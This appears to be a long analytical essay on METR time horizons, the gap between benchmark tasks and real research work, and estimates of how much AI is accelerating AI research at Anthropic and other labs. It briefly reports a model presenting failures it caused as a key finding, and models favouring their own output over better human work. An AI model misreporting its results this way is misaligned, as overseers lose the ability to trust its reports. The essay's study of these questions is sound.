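Kwa still defends only a few conclusions. He thinks time horizons turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people. He also thinks the individual estimates, though imprecise, cover such an enormous range that they show how fast AI has been improving at software and research tasks. For example, whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds doesn't matter for the trend. The numbers he considered most important in the 2025 paper were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date when that trend would reach one month of work. He never considered any one model's exact time horizon a main result.

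He admits in the same note for METR that the researchers did only as much work as they needed for a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people are expensive. That was enough to establish the long-run trend, but it left too little data for finer questions, and he grew more worried as models approached the limits of the test.

The slope is stable only under METR's definition of the time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines it as the length of the longest task at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that measure, the time horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period. This definition has some appeal because people also fail more often at longer tasks. But it depends on where the gradually falling success curves of the model and the testers cross, and when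 the curves are nearly parallel, a small error can move that point a long way. It also relies on the testers' failures, which Kwa thinks often had little to do with the tasks. For both reasons, METR's fixed success rate is the safer basis for a trend.

The growth rate of task length is therefore more reliable than the task lengths themselves, and the rate since 2019 is more reliable than the recent rate. Metavert reports that METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. That range is much narrower than the range for any leading model's task length, but it doesn't account for undetected cheating, changes in training or errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans.

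Yet an error in the trend's slope would affect forecasts more than an error in the latest measurement. If the November figure of about 40 hours is off by up to a factor of 2.3, the true time horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the recent growth rate, that moves the forecast date of a six-month time horizon by about four months in either direction. Using the long-run doubling time instead of the recent one delays it by 16 months.

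## Checking whether task length carries over to real research

If METR's November figure is right, the best agents have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about a week. A company could then predict how well its agents would do on similar tasks. It would be harder to predict how well the agents would do at the company's research, because research differs from the test tasks and agents may not be improving equally fast at both.

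### How the test tasks differ from research

A METR task begins with a clear goal. But a researcher asked to make a model better at reading long documents has to decide what counts as better, which tests would show it and how large a gain would justify the cost. A manager may change the request halfway through. The researcher also needs to know what colleagues have already tried, and there may be no written record of it.

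Kwa and colleagues gave neither their human testers nor their agents that background. This makes the comparison fair, but inside a company an agent would replace someone who has it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix the same software. If those ratios also hold for longer jobs, a 40-hour test task would take an insider about 2 to 8 hours.

Automatic scoring also makes the test tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, as METR puts it. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In follow-up work, they scored substantially lower when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using a scoring program.

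METR found the same gap in March 2026, when it asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code that agents had written. All of the code had passed automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. A success rate based on automatic tests can therefore be about twice the rate that matters to an employer. The agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human programmer would, so the study doesn't show how well they could do with feedback.

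### Why training favors work that software can check

Reinforcement learning depends on frequent feedback about what worked. A program that checks an attempt in one minute can give feedback about 43,000 times a month. A new research direction may take three months to show results, and if it fails, the cause may have been a bad idea or poor execution by the team.

A developer could ask experts to rate research ideas before they are tested. But experts' time is expensive, they often disagree, and the model may learn what they like instead of what works. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, the gap between models' coding ability and their research judgment could widen.

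Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures of AI capability around 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify, and would like to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics.

The gap would stay small if skills carried over from one kind of work to the other. An agent that has learned to look for its own mistakes in code might also look for them in an experiment. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that some skills do carry over. He also thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, so the standard training methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer. In his view, AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check,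 and people mistake this lag for a lack of improvement.

### Task length in other fields

When METR applied its method to other fields, time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. For visual computer use, where an agent has to work from what appears on a screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent that could complete five-hour programming tasks would therefore be limited to visual computer tasks of 3 to 7.5 minutes.

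Programs can check answers in both mathematics and software, so their similar time horizons fit the explanation based on training. The short time horizons for visual computer use don't fit it, because a program can also easily check this kind of work, for example whether an agent has filled in a form correctly. Thomas Kwa of METR attributes these short horizons partly to poor perception, so agents can be weak at a kind of work for reasons unrelated to how easy it is to check. This weakness matters little for AI research, most of which agents can do through text and code.

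A more troubling result comes from software itself. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, so models should have failed more often at the expensive jobs. But Kwa reports no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and he still doesn't know why. Either prices are a poor guide to hours, or length doesn't predict success on these jobs as it does on METR's tasks.

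### Work that a person has to judge

In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

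Kinniment and colleagues included more work of this sort in METR's November update. One task was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must therefore be lower than the standard for designs METR would want to use.

In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a dataset of this kind to test Opus 5.5 in September. Todd describes the dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), as more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and the test compares their scores.

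LMCA shows that judgment can be measured, but it scores models on agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points where it disagreed with them. The evaluation-design task is closer to real research, because METR's staff know what they need and would have to use the result. Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict from them how fast models will improve.

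METR's (2026) evaluation of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was similarly mixed. METR considered it a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. The main evidence was its performance on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

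In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) ran a more practical test by giving models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the output against the requirements they use for employees. The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because they would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it.

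The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

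This mistake is worse than a bug that crashes the code, because the experiment ran, produced numbers and led to a confident conclusion. Only someone who doubted the numbers would have found the fault. When each result determines the next experiment, one such conclusion could waste weeks of work.

Hong (2026) had tested six models by November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to have AI systems check one another's research.

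No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always fail the rest. The percentages are therefore more informative than the number of passes.

### Choosing between research ideas

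When designing an evaluation or analyzing an experiment, someone else has already decided what to study. Two tests come closer to measuring the ability to make that decision, and their results suggest different conclusions.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In November, Wang (2026) reran the test with newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

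With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would still reach 60% about one time in 25, and testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will. The August result is therefore weak evidence that any model had research judgment, and the November scores don't necessarily mean that newer models have less of it. But 92 pairs would have been enough to show it if newer models had come close to the human level.

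Todd cites a benchmark with more favorable results. Models have to design experiments to reach a stated goal, such as adapting a model to a particular task, and a model with better research taste needs less compute to get the same result. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. However, this benchmark has a fixed goal and a numerical outcome, whereas in *TASTE* the model has to judge which of two questions is more worth asking, before anyone has run an experiment.

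AI agents can already do better than experienced researchers when the goal is fixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

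This is strong evidence against the view that agents can only carry out other people's ideas. But it doesn't conflict with the poor results on *TASTE*, because an agent with a reliable score to aim for can make up for bad judgment by trying more things. Tests on small models take little compute, so an agent could try a hundred methods and keep the best without having to predict which one that would be. If each test needs a large share of a company's chips, the agent has to choose well before it starts, which is what models have done worst at.

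People also had to find and define the ten faults. If a company asked its agents to find the most dangerous fault that nobody has noticed yet, the job would be more like designing METR's evaluations.

### What agents do inside AI companies

Companies can observe agents doing actual research. In September, OpenAI published an analysis of what its research staff ask coding agents to do. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were producing more in every phase, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

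OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose for several task lengths from January to July. But people still often had to help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

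METR's agents get no such help, so a success at OpenAI often means less than a success on METR's test. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those probably include much of the work that requires judgment. The help and the omission both make OpenAI's agents look better. But OpenAI's researchers have been handing over longer and higher-level work as the agents improve. If the tasks in each group got harder over the year, the agents improved more than their success rates did.

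According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. OpenAI has commercial reasons to present its agents favorably, which makes this unfavorable finding somewhat more credible.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Parts of the research were becoming automated, but people were still involved. In the same month, METR found a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Both findings could be right, because the companies use different models and may organize their research differently.

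### Are real task lengths thirty times shorter?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put a number on the gap. He used the data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real task that each company's agents complete 80% of the time. He then converted the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizons they would have on METR's chart. Faisal gives Naam's estimates of the real task lengths, and multiplying them by Naam's ratios gives the benchmark lengths:

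| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| METR's chart, extrapolated to the same model | about 9 hours | about 6 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Ratio for the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The benchmark figure in the comparison is plausible. METR's 80% time horizons have been four to six times shorter than its 50% ones, so 9 hours at 80% corresponds to roughly 35 to 53 hours at 50%. That range includes the working week that METR's update gave for recent models. Naam also mentions a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, but that compares the company's internal figure with an estimate for the best models anywhere. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it compares a model with itself.

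The task lengths for real work are much less certain. Naam's conclusion fits OpenAI's statement that its models do worse on employees' tasks and Google's finding that people remain involved. Neither shows that the gap is 33-fold, and several things could make it look larger than it is.

The 33-fold gap may partly reflect a difference in whose time is measured. METR measures how long a task takes someone new to the project, while OpenAI's September analysis used the estimated time "a human would take". If that means one of OpenAI's own researchers, the two sets of hours aren't directly comparable. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests that this could account for a 5-fold to 18-fold difference, leaving a real gap of about 2-fold to 7-fold. The whole 33-fold gap would still matter to a company that wants to replace its researchers, since agents would have to match people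 who know the project, but it would mostly reflect missing context rather than an inability to do long tasks.

Another objection, which Naam discusses in an addendum, is that employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. Such requests can greatly shorten an agent's 80% time horizon. Take an agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours whose odds of success fall by a factor of 1.82 with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example of METR's curve. Its 80% time horizon is about 8 hours. If 15% of requests are impossible, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% time horizon drops to about 1.6 hours. If 19% are impossible, it drops to 15 minutes. At 20% or more, the agent can't reach 80% however short the tasks are.

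Vague requests, missing permissions and broken tools would have the same effect as impossible ones. Agents with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes could therefore still often complete jobs of several hours. Comparing 50% time horizons would be a better test, because a modest share of requests that can't be completed lowers them much less. In the same example, with 19% of requests impossible, the 50% time horizon would fall only from 40 hours to about 23.

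In an addendum, Naam also considers whether the Epoch Capabilities Index is the right measure and whether Anthropic might simply be far ahead. Epoch AI's own test gives some support to both objections. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly the same score on the index, but Fable 5.2 did 17 points better on real work. An index that misses a difference that large is an unreliable basis for estimating task lengths. The difference also means that OpenAI's data may be a poor guide to Anthropic's agents. Naam asks Anthropic to publish more evidence, which is reasonable, since Anthropic had METR redact most of the informative evidence from its assessment.

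More importantly for forecasts, Naam also says that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Faisal reports that the gap between the two has roughly tripled since June. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow by a factor of only about 2.6 from the start of June to the end of October, so the gap to METR's trend would not quite have tripled even if OpenAI's figure had not grown at all. Some of the widening is therefore probably because the extrapolations rose faster than METR's own measurements.

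The internal figure could also lag because researchers keep giving agents messier work. Five months of data from one company aren't enough to distinguish this from a real slowdown. Naam's evidence is good reason to reject the idea that an agent with a week-long time horizon can take over a week of a researcher's work, but it is much weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow.

### A fixed delay or a growing one

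A 33-fold gap between the time horizons for test tasks and real work is about five doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, real work is about 18 months behind and will stay that far behind, which is close to Todd's "couple of years". Naam and Todd could therefore agree on today's delay but disagree about the future, because Naam thinks the gap is widening and Todd expects existing trends to close it.

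The result depends on how fast agents improve at real work. Suppose their time horizon is 40 hours on test tasks and a thirty-third of that, about 73 minutes, on real research, and that the first keeps doubling every 3.6 months. It would then reach six months of work in 17 months. Real research would follow at these dates:

| Doubling time for real research | Months until 40 hours | Months until six months of work | Delay behind test tasks by then |
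|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 | 35 | 18 months |
| 5 months | 25 | 48 | 32 months |
| 7 months | 35 | 68 | 51 months |

If the starting gap really is 33-fold and task length doubles every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend for software, agents would first manage six-month research projects in 2032 instead of 2028. The doubling time again affects the date more than the starting point does.

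No one has measured a doubling time for work that requires judgment, but several results suggest steady improvement. Todd reports that models have improved on LMCA throughout the last three years and would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose over a year. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.

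Epoch AI's results are more mixed. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher in November than Fable 5.1 had in October, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra, so a new release evidently doesn't guarantee progress on open-ended work. *TASTE* shows no sign of progress, though it is too small to detect a modest amount.

Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. The first two are central to AI research. If they have improved at a steady rate since 2023 while progress in coding has sped up, they have already fallen further behind coding. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so the size of this gap may not be settled soon.

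The delay is most likely to stay roughly fixed for work that people can define well and check within days, because developers can train models on it and the agents' success rates at OpenAI have been rising. It is more likely to grow for choosing research directions, where feedback takes months and models have shown the least skill. An automated research team might therefore become excellent at answering research questions well before it becomes good at choosing which ones to study.

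AI research could also remove the delay by changing how models learn. Todd argues that a more efficient learning algorithm would let models pick up judgment from far fewer examples, and that finding one is probably a verifiable task itself, so it could take as little as a year. A company can check whether a new algorithm learns more from the same data. But ideas that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, and someone still has to decide which ones to test at scale.

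## Measuring the acceleration of AI research directly

Tests of realistic work show what agents can do when given a task, but not whether a company that uses those agents is making faster progress. Three figures are relevant to that question, and people often confuse them. The share of work done by AI is the fraction of a company's code, experiments or other output that AI produces. Labor uplift is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period.

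The three measures differed widely at Anthropic in 2026. Its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code, staff thought in October that AI made them about 12 times as productive, and the models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures are consistent because code is only part of research, and progress depends on more than labor.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also publishes a stricter measure, the share of work that AI does with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

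That is closer to what is needed to test the hypothesis, but two points can't determine a curve. A straight line through them reaches 100% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve is already at 92% in January 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

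A commenter at Redwood Research considers the share of work done by AI a nearly useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does. For example, a team that used to write 100 programs a year might still write those by hand, while its agents add 400 more that nobody would have bothered with before. AI's share of the programs would be 80%, but if each extra program is worth a twentieth as much as an old one, the value of the team's output would have risen by only 20%.

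### How much more researchers get done

The most rigorous way to measure uplift is to decide at random which tasks people may use AI for. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of 1.4 (1.2 instead of 0.84). Kwa (2026) attributes this partly to their inexperience with AI.

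Agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to today's tools. The trial is now useful mainly as evidence that self-reports can be unreliable.

METR published new data on developers in February 2026, but by then it had trouble running such a trial. Kwa explains that uplift had become so large that developers' preference for AI ruled out a randomized study. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial measures only the people and tasks that gain least. That may be why Daniel Kokotajlo treated METR's estimate of 1.04 as something like a lower bound. When METR surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers instead, they reported an average uplift of around 2.

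Anthropic's staff have reported greater uplift. In late 2025, the heaviest users gave a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. wunan quotes these figures from a critic who suspected they were inflated. By March 2026, the median in a staff survey was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. It also asks Anthropic to state its own view of the uplift precisely, or to say so if it doesn't think the survey means much.

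Dividing 4 by the factor of 1.4 from METR's trial would give about 2.8, but nobody has shown that the same correction applies to other people using much better tools. Self-reports can also contain an error that grows as AI improves. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham calls work that people take on only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". If an agent helps someone finish a 20-hour job in one hour, that person may report an uplift of 20. But if the result was worth only two hours of ordinary work, which is why nobody had done it before, the real uplift was 2.

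Surveys can also provide unwarranted reassurance. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which had used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed about the risk but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

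METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the main evidence on the acceleration of AI progress. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

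*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to run those models. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic decided which non-public evidence the public could see.

METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes the redactions.

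Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. This matters because much of the worry about an intelligence explosion is that capabilities research would speed up more than safety research, and the check could have provided direct evidence about that.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

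### What "twice as fast" rests on

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Claude models' scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Building the index also requires assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. When METR varied such assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Gregory Lewis raised the same problem of unequal units about time horizons.

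Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores less reliable. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterward look like acceleration.

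The unreleased models are evidence of a real change in pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump with Claude Mythos and the pace otherwise stayed the same. METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline by dating each from the day most employees could use it. The newer internal models kept to the faster pace, which made a single jump less plausible.

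Earlier estimates had also been rising. Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 in the documentation for a later Haiku model. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These estimates share much of their data, so they are not independent confirmation, but they make a figure near 1.1 harder to believe.

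### How much of it comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part during the first months, in late 2025.

AI at Anthropic still mostly assists people. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. METR found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

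Tadepalli objects that the 80% leaves out compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Once he counts that compute as a separate cause, AI's share drops below half. With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, labor would get 55% of the credit if both inputs grew by the same factor, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

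An incentive doesn't measure how much research has sped up. The extra compute is also arguably an effect of AI, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy it for slower researchers. It is fair to count it that way when estimating a company's actual pace, but not when estimating the pace of a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which there would be no extra compute to buy.

Readers can't settle the dispute from the published evidence because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but he defended the redactions as a way to keep commercially sensitive details from rivals. Publishing the details could also speed up the process METR was investigating. But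 withholding them, METR wrote, leaves the public relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can examine the index calculation and its alternatives, but they have to trust the 80% figure and METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers that finding one of the most significant in the report.

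### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If Anthropic's progress has doubled mainly because of AI, its researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps:

| Step | Assumption | Speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities overall | METR's central estimate is right | 2 |
| Better algorithms | Training compute grows no faster than before | 2 to 3 |
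| Labor, at first | Labor and compute for experiments matter equally | 4 to 9 |
| Labor, after several months | New ideas get harder to find | about 10 |

Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress and compute the other third. If total progress doubles from 1 to 2 while compute still contributes 0.33, algorithms must supply 1.67 instead of 0.67, which is 2.5 times as much. If each used to supply half, the factor is 3. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figure is uncertain and AI did not cause all of the acceleration.

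Finding better algorithms takes labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of compute. With no extra compute, a threefold speedup therefore takes nine times the labor.

The last step accounts for easy ideas running out sooner when research goes faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute roughly made up for the rising difficulty. Hiring hasn't sped up to match the new pace, so AI has to supply a growing difference. Chan and colleagues estimate that labor must grow by about 65% for each doubling of software quality. If algorithms used to double in quality every 4.5 months and now improve 2.5 times as fast, three months at the new pace bring one more doubling than three months at the old pace. That raises the required uplift from between 4 and 9 to between 7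 and 15. This is only an indication, because the 65% comes from a model that leaves out compute, but it is near Cotra's 10.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting a researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This is called serial uplift, whereas parallel uplift compares AI's help to having more researchers. Having ten times as many researchers would help less than a tenfold serial uplift, because they would lose time to coordination and duplicate one another's work. Anthropic probably could not have matched a serial uplift of 10 by hiring any number of people.

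Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the squaring is the main reason. If the true acceleration were 1.4 (the figure for all developers' models), algorithms would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the initial labor uplift would be 2.6 to 3.2. If the pace did double but AI caused only half of the increase, the uplift would be 3 to 4.

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the figure Anthropic's staff report, about 12. But the staff figure comes from informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack, where employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The match is weak evidence for the estimate, given how people misjudged their own speed in METR's trial.

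### An estimate from lines of code

Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa asked how much more research that increase would make possible if AI helped only with coding.

In his simplest model, research output is (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β), where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and AI increases code output eightfold while other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

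This result hardly depends on whether coding can replace other work. If it mostly can't, researchers would have shifted time from coding to other work, and the amount of code could have grown eightfold only if AI made coding more than 20 times as fast, which would have freed up a lot of their time. If coding can easily replace other work, researchers would now be coding almost all day, and the same growth would require coding to be only about 4 times as fast. The uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases. The model rules out a complete bottleneck, where every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, because even instant coding would then free up only half of the day, and the amount of code could at most double rather than grow eightfold.

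AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers Kwa's range to between 2.3 and 2.7. He settles on about 2.5.

The argument is weaker if the new lines are worth less than the old ones. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by a central value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which gives an uplift of around 2. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that, after adjusting for this, about half of the remaining code might have very little value. That leaves 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

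Kwa answers that wordiness can't explain the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models are not much wordier. This is a good reply to the objection about wordiness, but a weaker one to the possibility that people are having agents write more and more code that hardly matters.

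The measurements of uplift now look like this:

| Source | Period | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's randomized trial | Early 2025 | 0.84 |
| Anthropic's heaviest users (median) | Late 2025 | 2 |
| Anthropic's staff survey (median) | March 2026 | 4 |
| Kwa, from lines of code | April–June 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls (mean) | October 2026 | about 12 |
| Cotra, from METR's assessment | October 2026 | about 10 |

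Kwa's and Cotra's estimates conflict less than they appear to. Kwa's is several months older and excludes any help with planning, analysis or writing. Using the same exponents as Tadepalli, he converts his 2.83 into software research that is 1.77 times as fast. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, capabilities would improve about 1.5 times as fast. The difference between 1.5 in the spring and 2 in October would have to come from better models, help with more than code, some contribution from causes other than AI, or an error in one of the estimates.

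### Whether the acceleration would continue by itself

Progress can double in pace without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it doesn't depend on growth in staff or compute, and Anthropic was adding both while METR measured its pace.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity was rising 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, short of the 15% needed. The later self-reports allow a crude update. Reported uplift tripled between the March survey and the October polls. Claude Sonnet models gained about 1.3 points a month in 2024 and early 2025. At that pace they would have gained 9 points over those seven months, or 18 at double the pace. Tripling over 9 to 18 points is a rise of between 6% and 12% per point.

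By that calculation, the loop was still below the 15% threshold, even if what staff reported is accurate. But the threshold could be as low as about 7%, which is within the range, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether Anthropic is above or below it.

Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that one ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 55% of the original. It can never fall below 50%, however much further AI improves that process. Some programs also have little room to improve, since one that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

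Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimizing algorithms while its broader abilities improve much more slowly. METR's finding is compatible with this because METR's index covers well-specified tasks. A narrow acceleration could still speed up AI research for a while, but AI companies might end up with systems that excel at improving benchmark scores and not much else.

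### Anthropic's twofold threshold

A doubled pace also has consequences under Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

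In April, Anthropic had described its acceleration as well short of such a doubling. In its public Risk Report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but Brinsa reports that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

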